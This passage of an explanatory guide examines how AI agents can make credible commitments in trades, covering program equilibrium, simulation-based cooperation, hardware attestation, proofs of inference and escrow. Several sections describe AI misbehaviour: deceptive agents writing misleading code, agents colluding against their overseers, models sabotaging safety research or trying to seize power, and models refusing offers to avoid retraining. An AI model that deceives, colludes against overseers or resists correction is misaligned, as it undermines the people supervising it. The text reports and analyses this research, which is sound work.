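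But an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to end the cooperation. Two firms that each wrote their own version of the program would defect against each other, although both meant to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds whose programs have to differ because each contains code for that fund's causes. A buyer and a seller also do different jobs, so they would have to agree in advance on one joint program covering both roles.

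### Cooperating on proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, studied programs that test the other program's behaviour instead of its text. One of them, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches a formal system of arithmetic for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

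No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because the formal system proves only true statements. DupocBot defects against a program that always defects, since no proof of cooperation exists. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates if k is large enough for it to find a proof.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress and mutual defection. The reason they cooperate is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The theorem applies to DupocBot as follows.

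1. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself".
2. Suppose P has a proof of at most k symbols. DupocBot's search will find it, and DupocBot will cooperate. P is then true.
3. Step 2 relies only on DupocBot's code, so the formal system can prove it too. The system can therefore prove "if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. A version that Andrew Critch published in 2019 guarantees that a proof of at most k symbols exists once k is large enough.
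5. Both copies find such a proof, and both cooperate.

Step 4 may look like a trick, since "if P is provable, then P is true" doesn't seem to give any reason to believe P. Löb's argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P is true." Logicians can construct such a sentence for any P.

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Together with L itself, that gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
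2. The system has already proved that if P is provable, P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. The last sentence of step 2 is L, so the system has now proved L.
4. Because L has a proof, the system can prove that L is provable. L then gives P.

The argument never has to follow one copy checking the other checking the first, which is how it avoids the regress.

A small change to the program reverses the result. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. The same argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though it sounds more generous than DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues also solved an open problem by showing that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet.

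Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the earlier literature. Critch, Dennis and Russell had claimed that a certain program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone when k is large enough. Specialists misjudged this program even though it is only a few lines long, so a buyer should be cautious about its own reading of a longer one.

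Proof-based cooperation is also far from practical. Searching all proofs up to a useful length would take too long, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do instead of running them. Their proofs fill about 159,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and Claude models wrote most of it. They still could not settle some outcomes. A program may cooperate only because its own proof search has failed, and the shortest proof of that failure may be too long for DupocBot to find. Whether that proof is too long depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

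### Cooperating by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld avoided proofs altogether in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program follows two instructions:

- With a small probability ε, cooperate.
- Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its input, and do whatever it does.

Two copies would simulate each other forever without the first instruction, which gives each level of simulation a chance ε of ending the chain. The probability that the chain is still running after n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. If ε is 0.01, the average chain has 100 levels, and fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 500. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one above it copies that move, and so on back to the top, so two copies always cooperate and earn 2 each.

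Now suppose one player switches to a program that always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates with it with probability ε and otherwise copies its defection. The defector earns on average

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

which is less than 2 if ε is below 1/2.

Defecting only some of the time doesn't pay either. If the new program cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability r = ε + (1 − ε)q. The new program's average payoff is

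1 + 2r − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

When ε is below 1/2, this rises with q and reaches 2 at q = 1. No other program can earn more than 2, so two copies of Oesterheld's program form a program equilibrium. The calculation assumes that every program halts and that each run draws its own random numbers.

Two firms could write this program in different styles, or choose different values of ε, and still cooperate. But the program sometimes cooperates with a cheat. With ε = 0.01, a buyer's agent using it would pay 1% of the time even when the other agent was certain to cheat, losing an average of 0.6 per trade.

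The dataset trade may not need ε. If the seller's program checks only whether the payment has arrived, the buyer can run it with the input "payment received" and pay if it delivers. There is no regress, because the seller's program doesn't have to predict the buyer's.

Simulation works only if the other program cannot distinguish a trial run from the real one. A seller's program that checks its bank balance could deliver in the trial, then keep the money without delivering when the 60 is actually there.

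### Why the temptation disappears

If the buyer of the dataset reads the seller's program before paying, the seller has to choose that program before it has the money.

| Program the seller submits | What the buyer does | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver if paid | Pays | 20 |
| Keep the money | Doesn't pay | 0 |

The seller submits the program that delivers, so it never compares 20 with 60, and its promise is no longer time-inconsistent. Requiring the policymaker to publish a fixed program before people set wages and prices would solve the same problem in Kydland and Prescott's model.

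A seller that reasons purely causally can see that submitting the program that delivers will cause the buyer to pay. It doesn't need to be honest or to follow functional or updateless decision theory.

This works only if the seller can't change the program afterwards. If it can edit the code once it has the 60, or secretly run a different program, it still decides on the due date whether to keep its promise, and the temptation to break it is again 40.

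Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that the theory assumes rational people design the programs, and doesn't explain how an agent could learn to cooperate in this way by itself. Agents that write their own programs will need to learn this.

### Language models that read and write programs

Early attempts to have programs analyse one another went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

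Language models are much better at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave them 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the right answers. One version of the test removed comments and class names, so that a name such as "TitForTat" could not give the answer away. Another scrambled every name. The table shows how often some of the models were right.

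| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, told to reason step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The models were following the logic of the code, since scrambling the names in it barely affected the better ones' performance. They made more mistakes on programs that use random numbers. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

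Whether 88% accuracy is good enough for the buyer depends on the sellers it meets. Suppose its agent is right 88% of the time about programs that deliver and about programs that don't. If half of all sellers submit programs that deliver, 88% of those the agent approves will deliver. If only one in six do, the figure drops to 59%, just below the reliance threshold of 0.6. Dishonest sellers would also try to fool the agent, unlike the people who wrote the benchmark programs.

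In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game. Before writing it, the agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage, and the new programs could read each other as they ran. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can either collect coins of their own colour or harm the other player by taking theirs.

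The deceptive agents often wrote code to mislead their opponents but didn't score much higher than them. All three types did best against cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could become established, so open code did not eliminate deception.

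The experiment is limited evidence for program equilibrium. The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. That strategy works because the game is repeated, and it doesn't require access to the opponent's code. The buyer of the dataset pays only once, so it can't rely on tit for tat.

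### Strategies written in plain language

If a language model will interpret the other player's code anyway, the players could publish their strategies in words instead. Glass tested this with a game in which one player, the dictator, holds 60 and either splits it equally with a recipient or keeps it all. The dictator is in much the same position as a seller that has already been paid. Each player's strategy is a short document, and the dictator's decision may depend on what the recipient's document says. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and worked out what the dictator's strategy required.

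Glass entered nine strategies and had each play dictator to all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. It scored an amount v as ln(1 + v) points to reflect that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. Sharing therefore lowered the dictator's score by 0.68 points and raised the recipient's by 3.43. These are the three highest and two lowest total scores.

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
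|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative players, except those who are too generous to selfish ones | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Conditional strategies beat both unconditional ones. The decisions barely depended on which model interpreted the documents. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 78.

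When Mirror meets Mirror, however, the documents don't determine the outcome, because both agents follow the rule whether they both share or both take. DupocBot avoids this problem with Löb's theorem, and Oesterheld's program avoids it with ε. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing, which Glass thinks is probably what the strategy's author intended, but a less charitable interpreter could have chosen taking. So if a buyer and a seller each promise to perform if the other will, they should also state who goes first.

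Strategies written to encourage cooperation can also clash. Cooperation coalition takes from players who share with everyone, because their generosity makes selfishness profitable. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from those players, so the two strategies end up taking from each other.

Glass picked the nine strategies, and a different selection could change the ranking. A more serious limitation for the buyer is that an outside model carried out the players' strategies, so no player could publish one policy and follow another. The game suggests that a seller can gain by publishing a policy of conditional cooperation, but it can't show whether a seller would stick to its policy after being paid.

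### When agents see only part of each other

A seller is unlikely to reveal everything. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when each program has only partial information about the other, using Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs slightly different from those above. Each program received a probability for each of eight possible opponents, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. It added up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperated if the total reached a set threshold, which represented its level of caution.

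The researchers varied transparency from 0, where a program learned nothing about which opponent it faced, to 1, where it knew exactly. For each level, they worked out the equilibria and simulated populations in which more successful programs spread.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When caution was 0.8 and programs that behaved more alike were harder to tell apart, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation existed, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation. If the programs required certainty, they cooperated only under full transparency.

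A real buyer can't use these thresholds to decide how much of a seller's code it needs to see, because it has no list of eight possible sellers. The result also depends on how the researchers filled in the outcomes that logic has not settled. When they made the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

A theorem in the same paper is more useful. Suppose each player can make its program take a different action without changing anything the other player sees. Then simple program equilibria, without random choices between programs, lead to the same outcomes as the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect, however much irrelevant information they share.

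A seller could publish 99% of its code and still give the buyer no reason to pay, if the missing 1% controls whether the seller sends the file. Testing has the same weakness, because the seller can change how the program responds to any input the buyer didn't test. The buyer should ask to see the code that runs after the payment arrives, and everything that code depends on.

Duclaux and colleagues worried more about too much cooperation, because agents that can read each other's programs may also find it easier to collude against the people overseeing them.

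### Secrets in the program

Both sides of a trade may have good reasons to keep their programs private. If the seller's program reveals that the work costs 40, the buyer could offer 41 instead of 60. If the buyer's program reveals which 500 rows it will check, the seller could label those rows carefully and fill in the other 9,500 at random.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how such secrets can prevent an agreement that both sides want. In its example, one country offers to divide a disputed territory with another, but doesn't know whether the other's army is weak or strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong country rejects the offer and goes to war. The strong country could avoid this by letting inspectors confirm its strength. But the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which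 the first country could then attack. So the strong country keeps them out, and the two go to war even though war harms both.

The proposed solution makes disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device that reads the other's device before revealing anything. If the other device will use the information only as agreed, both sides reveal what they know and carry out the agreement. Otherwise, the device withholds its information and acts to limit what the other side can gain. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if the other side tried to hold its payoff down. This includes every such outcome that is efficient, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

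In DiGiovanni and Clifton's basic proof, each device has to recognise one particular opposing device, so it is as fragile as the program that cooperates only with its copy. They therefore also extended Oesterheld's simulation method. With the resulting programs, no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching to a different one. In both versions, the other side must be able to verify whatever a device reveals. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that existing systems could not do this, and they presented their result as an upper limit on cooperation.

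The buyer and seller can use a simpler version of the idea. The seller can refuse to show its costs until the buyer's program is bound to a price of 60. The buyer can leave the 500 rows out of its program and choose them at random after delivery.

### Why neural networks are harder to read

The programs in these studies are short pieces of ordinary code, but a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are often billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why one agent can't simply read another's weights as it would read source code: the numbers have no clear structure, many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and feeding one network's weights into another would take far too much computation.

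One approach is to have language models write each agent's strategy as ordinary code, which other agents can then read. The tests of this approach used games where the players mostly want the same outcome, so the results are little evidence of how it would work with an agent that would gain by breaking its word.

Of the three ways of cooperating, simulation is the most practical for neural networks. Checking for an exact copy still works, since a computer can compare two files of weights, but any further training breaks the match. Proof is the least promising, because no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do, and there are few shortcuts for a large network. To simulate the seller, the buyer can run the seller's model with the seller's instructions and a message that the payment has arrived, without needing to understand how the model works. However, the model may respond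 differently to the real conversation a week later.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, and some of their results look like evidence of intention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented candidate rhymes internally before it began a line of verse. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line with a different ending. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to recognise deceptive replies. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies by mistake, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. They still considered it too weak to be a reliable defence against deception.

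The buyer's main difficulty is that these methods examine what the model is doing now. A seller's agent that sincerely intends to deliver isn't lying when it promises, so even a perfect lie detector would pass it. It may change its mind only when the payment arrives, so there may be no plan to cheat to find before then. Watching the model's internal activity on the due date could reveal the change, but the seller would already have the 60.

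Interpretability findings also apply only to the set-up that researchers examined. Rios-Sialer and colleagues made Qwen3-4B more patient by altering its internal activity, and a seller's operator could alter a model's activity after an inspection to make it less patient. Interpretability can therefore help the buyer catch an agent that already plans to cheat, but it can't replace a decision that the seller fixes in advance.

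Most AI agents combine ordinary code with calls to a language model, so the buyer should find out which one controls delivery. If ordinary code starts the job when the payment arrives and sends the file when the job is done, the buyer can read that code and check that nothing in it lets the seller keep the money without delivering. If the code instead calls a language model to choose the next step, the buyer can't tell from the code whether the seller will deliver.

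## Confirm which system is running and whether the evidence is real

Reading the seller's program helps the buyer only if that program is still in charge on the due date. Suppose the buyer has inspected an agent and believes that it keeps its word with probability 0.95, but there is a 30% chance that a different system will handle the order. If the substitute keeps half its promises, the probability of delivery is

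0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

If the substitute never delivers, the probability falls to 0.665. Both figures are above the reliance threshold of 0.6, so the buyer should pay in either case. It should not pay if the chance of such a substitute is above 37%.

If a check revealed beforehand which system would handle the order, the buyer could pay only when the inspected system would handle it, and would gain 24.5 on average. Without the check, the buyer gains 21.5 if the substitute keeps half its promises and 6.5 if it keeps none, so the check is worth at most 3 in the first case and 18 in the second.

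A seller that intends to cheat will run the honest agent during the inspection and replace it after receiving the 60. The 30% therefore has to cover everything that might happen up to the due date, but most checks cover only a single moment.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Cost | What the buyer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Very low | That the seller runs this file |
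| Attestation by secure hardware | A certain program is running on a genuine chip | Low | The chip's maker and whoever has access to the machine |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | A certain model produced a certain output | Very high | That the seller didn't choose the output from many attempts |
| Statistical test | Answers to test questions look like those of a certain model | Low to moderate | That other questions go to the same model |

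### Hashes of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single number in the file gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under the functions in common use. A seller can therefore commit to a model by publishing only its hash.

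1. The seller publishes the hash of its model's weights before the sale.
2. An auditor whom the seller trusts with the weights tests the model and confirms that the tested file has the published hash.
3. If there is a dispute, the auditor computes the hash of the file that the seller then produces. A match means that the weights are the same.

Hashing even a very large model takes minutes. If the model is open-weight, the buyer can download it instead of relying on the auditor.

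But the seller can publish the hash of one model and run another. It can also run the right model with the instruction "keep any payment you can", which leaves the hash of the weights unchanged. The seller should also publish hashes of the agent's instructions, surrounding code and settings, and the buyer needs some way to check that the machine doing the work is running exactly what was hashed.

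### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation provides that link. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The buyer can check what is inside it as follows.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate that lets others recognise the key's signatures.
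2. The seller loads its agent into the protected area, and the chip computes a hash of the software. That software in turn checks the hash of the model's weights before loading them.
3. The buyer sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the software's hash and the random number.
5. The buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the program it inspected. The random number shows that the report is new.
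6. The report also includes a public key created by the program inside the protected area. The buyer accepts only messages signed with the matching private key, so another machine cannot answer in the program's place.

The protection has little effect on speed. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which it changed performance by no more than 7%. The paper also lists known attacks that recover secrets from a program's timing or its pattern of memory use.

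A seller that owns the machine may also be able to forge its attestation reports. In October 2025, academic researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted the keys used to sign these reports from fully updated machines, and anyone with such a key can produce a fake. The buyer should therefore prefer hardware in a data centre whose operator gains nothing from the sale. Rival governments would face the same problem on a larger scale. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) surveys methods they could use, including human inspectors and access to staff as well as cryptography and hardware.

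Genuine attestation doesn't guarantee delivery either. The seller can switch off the machine or stop the payment message from reaching the program. An attestation report from the day of the sale also doesn't show what will be running a week later. The buyer can ask for another report on the due date, but by then it has already paid. Proof-carrying contracts, which rely on attestation, are meant to make payment depend on such evidence.

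### Proofs that a model produced an output

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip. Inference means running a trained model to get an output. The seller first commits to the weights, for instance with a hash. It then runs the model, expresses every step of the calculation as equations, and produces a short proof that all the equations hold. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the weights, but still has to trust the mathematics behind the proof system and the translation of the model into equations.

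Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Proof systems handle addition and multiplication with fairly little computation, but neural networks also apply non-linear functions, such as setting every negative number to zero. Guo (2026) reports in *The Deterministic Horizon* an overhead of 110 to 190 times for each non-linear operation. The overhead for a whole model may differ because it also depends on the rest of the calculation.

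In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At one run per row and 15 minutes per proof, proving all 10,000 rows would take one machine 104 days, but the seller has promised delivery in seven. The buyer could instead ask for proofs of 50 rows that it picks at random afterwards, or of the single run in which the agent decided whether to deliver.

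A proof about that decision can still mislead, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. If the agent decides to deliver 95% of the time, a seller that runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one refusal. The seller can then present a valid proof that the agreed model refused. To prevent this, the buyer and the seller can each contribute a number before the run and use the two together to determine the random choices. Attestation needs the same precaution, since a seller can also restart a protected program.

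### Testing a model from outside

Even without the seller's help, the buyer can question the seller's model and compare its answers with those of a copy it trusts. Suppose the genuine model answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and a likely substitute does so 60% of the time. The buyer asks the question 20 times in separate conversations and accepts the model if at least 16 of the answers are yes. The genuine model passes about 96% of the time and the substitute about 5%.

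*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a more general test that compares whole samples of text. The researchers applied it to commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of the 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Such differences may have causes other than fraud. For example, providers often store weights with less precision to save money, which can change the answers.

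If the model's weights are secret, the buyer needs a trusted set of its earlier answers to compare with. The seller can also defeat the test by sending anything that looks like a test question to the genuine model and sending real orders to a different one.

Even a perfect identity check doesn't make the inspected agent more reliable. In the example, certainty that no substitute will run raises the probability of delivery only to 0.95, the inspected agent's own reliability. If that agent kept only half its promises, the buyer should not pay it, even with its identity confirmed. The right model with the right weights may still break its promise because the buyer misjudged it, because its instructions allow it to, or because it meets a situation that nobody tested.

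### Binding an agent to forget

Secure hardware can also limit what an agent does with information. Suppose the buyer could inspect the whole finished dataset before paying. It could then keep a copy and refuse to pay, which would leave it with 100 instead of 40. The seller foresees this and won't show the data. This is the economist Kenneth Arrow's information paradox, in which buyers want to see information before paying for it but no longer need to pay once they have seen it.

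Schlegel and Sun study what happens if an agent can commit to forgetting. They imagine a pill, X, that permanently erases chosen memories. The other players can see that someone has taken it, and the person who took it remembers doing so. In game theory, forgetting means that an agent can no longer tell apart situations it could otherwise distinguish, and so cannot act on the difference.

Software could achieve something similar with a trusted execution environment.

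1. The buyer and the seller agree on an inspection program and load it into the protected area.
2. Each uses attestation to confirm that this program is running and has no way to send the rows out.
3. The program reads the dataset and reports only "accept" or "reject".
4. If the buyer pays, the program releases the data. Otherwise it deletes everything.

Now a buyer that refuses to pay gets 0 instead of 100, so it does better to pay and gain 40. The report should be only one word, because a long explanation of a rejection could contain parts of the dataset. The seller should also prevent repeated inspections that reveal a little more each time. Schlegel and Sun point to one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets. Practical versions rely on secure hardware, so an attack on the hardware could let the buyer keep a hidden copy.

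Forgetting stops the buyer from stealing the data but not from haggling over the price. By the time of the inspection, the seller has already spent 40 on the work. If it has no other customer, it is better off accepting 10 than keeping a dataset it can't sell. The two sides would still have to fix the price in advance.

*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, applies the idea to negotiation. Each side sends an AI delegate into a secure environment, where they can discuss secrets freely. The delegates publish whatever they agree on, and then the environment and their memories are erased. In the example of the disputed territory, the strong country could reveal its army's strength without leaving the other side a record of its weak point. The published agreement has to contain all the terms, because neither delegate will remember them.

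### Who stands behind an agent

Even if the buyer knows exactly which program is running, it may have nobody to complain to. It needs evidence that the agent represents a principal that will accept the debt. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, lists what such evidence requires in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026): a verifiable identity for the agent, defined limits on what it may do, and a way to trace each action to a person who can withdraw the agent's authority.

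Digital signatures can meet these requirements. For example, the seller's principal signs a statement that the holder of a certain key may sell datasets for up to 100 each until the end of the month. The agent uses that key to sign its promise to the buyer. Before paying, the buyer checks both signatures, the limits and the expiry date, and asks whether the principal has withdrawn the authority. If the limit were 50, the principal could deny having agreed to a sale at 60.

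The buyer must also know that the principal's key belongs to the firm the principal claims to be, and that nobody has stolen it. The terms should state that withdrawing an agent's authority prevents new promises but leaves existing ones in force. Otherwise the principal could take the payment, withdraw the authority and claim that nobody owes the buyer the data.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, works similarly. Users sign "mandates" that record what an agent may buy and on what conditions, so a shop can check that a customer authorised a purchase. This mainly protects the seller. The buyer of the dataset is worried that the seller won't deliver, and a valid payment mandate doesn't prevent that.

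Shikiar reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay platform already supports purchases by AI agents, and that Visa's data show such transactions moving from pilots to real deployment within a year. He also writes that businesses hesitate when the stakes are high. His organisation promotes standards of this kind, so he has an interest in concluding that they are needed.

Registries are meant to make an agent's identity and past conduct visible to strangers. Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis and colleagues proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025. It defines three registries for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description. The reputation registry collects feedback from customers, and the validation registry records the results of outside checks, which may include attestation. The registries went live on Ethereum's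 main network in January 2026.

Even with a permanent public record, which makes bad reviews harder to hide, a seller can invent good ones. According to ERC-8004, fake accounts can inflate an agent's reputation. If a fake customer and its review together cost 1, a cheat that hopes to take 60 from one buyer can get 30 good reviews for half that amount. ERC-8004 also makes each identity a transferable token, so a cheat could buy an honest firm's identity along with its history. A customer should therefore check when a seller's identity was last transferred.

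### When the promiser controls everything the other side sees

All of these checks assume that the buyer's agent can do its own calculations on a machine it trusts, because cryptography cannot protect an agent that has no reliable way to calculate. If the agent ran on the seller's computers, the seller could alter the code that checks signatures, or edit the agent's memory so that it recalled a successful check that never took place.

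AI models are in roughly this position when their own developer makes them a promise. *Being honest with AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes them as epistemically very vulnerable because people have so much control over them. A laboratory might still want a model to believe it. If it suspected that a model's goals conflicted with its own, it could offer the model something in return for revealing where other copies had secretly sabotaged safety research. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, supporters of such deals argue that a model that could try to seize power but might fail could choose to cooperate if given the option.

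The model has to decide whether the offer is real. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the offer being real, then sees evidence that an honest laboratory would always provide. The probability stays at 0.5 if a deceptive laboratory could always fake that evidence, but rises to 0.91 if it could do so only one time in ten. The model therefore has to estimate how hard the evidence would be to fake.

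*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* proposes a chain of reasoning for a model that does AI research inside the laboratory.

1. The model sets aside the possibility that everything it believes is false, because in that case nothing it did would help.
2. It can trust much of its knowledge of AI research, because the laboratory needs that knowledge to be accurate for the model to be useful.
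3. This knowledge includes how well people can plant false beliefs in models. The model can test it by trying to plant some in another copy of itself.
4. It can then judge what it would cost to fake the evidence for the offer. If faking would be impossible, or would cost more than keeping the promise, the offer is probably real.

The third step is the weakest. It relies on an assumption that the post calls somewhat dubious, since a model could be useful for most research without knowing much about how to deceive models. The laboratory could also falsify the results of the model's experiments. Training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents already implants plausible false beliefs reasonably well, and larger models appear no more resistant. According to the post, current models have no secure source of information in their initial training, later training or conversations.

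The post suggests halting some research on planting beliefs, so that models have at least one source they can trust. The drawback is that evaluators use similar methods to stop models from recognising tests. A model that suspects a test has good reason to refuse an offer, because admitting that its goals differ might lead to retraining instead of payment.

The fourth step works better for small promises. If convincing fake evidence would cost $5 million, a laboratory has no financial reason to fake an offer worth $1 million, but it might fake one worth $100 million. The model may therefore be less likely to believe a larger offer. Reusing the same fake evidence for many offers also lowers the cost of each deception.

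Even if an offer is credible, the model may be unable to keep what it receives. A laboratory could transfer money to an account, give the model the password, and then take the money back. AI systems have no legal right to own property or enforce a contract. The post therefore favours payments that are prompt, verifiable by the model, and irreversible.

Other proposals try to make longer-term promises believable. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) aims to let models trust a company when it makes an honest offer. Staff and outsiders could hold the company to a published policy, but the model would also need to know that the policy is real. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests that the laboratory sign a legal contract with trusted people, who in turn promise to act for the model. A court could enforce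 the contract, but the model would still depend on those people's promise, which it could not enforce.

One reader objected to Nardo that the arrangement would give an AI system more ways to manipulate society. A reader of *Being honest with AIs* argued that honesty alone cannot support very large deals, and that he would not lend a million dollars on good faith even to people he considers honest. Another reader, replying to the post on barriers to trade, objected that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for their country or for humanity. The post's author agreed and would welcome governments taking the companies' place.

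Another argument against such deals is that a laboratory could always get the same behaviour for less money by lying, so it would never make an honest offer and a clever model would never believe one. This assumes that a convincing lie costs less than the payment and that being caught does the laboratory no harm. A laboratory that expects to bargain with later models has a reason to pay, because those models may learn how it treated earlier ones, but they would learn this from training data that the laboratory selects. Trustees outside the laboratory could keep their own record of what it paid, provided that later models could reach them through a channel the laboratory could not alter.

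## Make a breach impossible or unprofitable

If the buyer still puts p, the probability that the seller delivers, below 0.6, it can propose different terms that either prevent the seller from keeping the money without delivering or make doing so unprofitable.

| Device | What it needs | What it stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow: a third party holds the payment | A reliable way to tell whether the seller delivered | The seller keeping the payment without delivering | The buyer won't confirm delivery, or the seller bribes whoever checks it |
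| Bond: the seller loses a deposit if caught | Probability of detection × bond of at least 40 | Breaches that someone can detect and prove | One bond backs too many promises |
| Repetition: the buyer returns only if the seller delivers | A continuation factor of at least 2/3, and no known last trade | Giving up a steady income for one payment | An unusually large order, or a final one |
| Stages: the two sides trade in small parts | Parts that are useful separately | Large losses | The seller cheats at the last stage or holds back the last part |
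| Reputation: other buyers learn of a breach | A name that is costly to replace | Cheating one customer after another | The seller starts again under a new name |
| Mediator: a third party acts for both sides | Control over both the payment and the file | One side performing when the other doesn't | The mediator favours one side |
| Proof-carrying contract: software checks a proof before each action | Exact terms and a sealed system to run the agent in | Forbidden actions, and payment before completion | The terms leave out something important |
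| Legal claim | A principal with a known identity and assets | Breaches worth suing over | Suing costs more than the buyer could recover |

### Escrow

In escrow, the buyer gives its 60 to a third party, which pays the seller on delivery and otherwise returns the money. The seller earns 20 by delivering and 0 by not delivering, so it is no longer tempted to cheat.

Some payment systems for AI agents instead take payment before the seller delivers. Coinbase's x402, launched in May 2025, does this when software pays for data or computing as part of a web request. *TessPay* (2026) points out that paying first suits small purchases better than large ones, and proposes holding the money until the seller's agent provides evidence of its work. ERC-8183, a proposal from February 2026, defines a standard escrow for the Ethereum blockchain.

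If the third party waits for the buyer to confirm delivery, the buyer may cheat instead. It already has data worth 100, so if it can get a refund by staying silent, it ends up with 100 rather than the 40 it would have after confirming. A seller that foresees this won't start work. If the money stays locked up when the buyer is silent, the buyer has 40 either way, but it could demand a discount in return for confirming.

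One possible solution is for both sides to pay a deposit. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an escrow program in which the buyer and the seller each deposit twice the price. When the buyer confirms, the buyer gets back half its deposit and the seller receives three times the price. At a price of 60, the payoffs are as follows, with the buyer's first.

| | Buyer confirms | Buyer never confirms |
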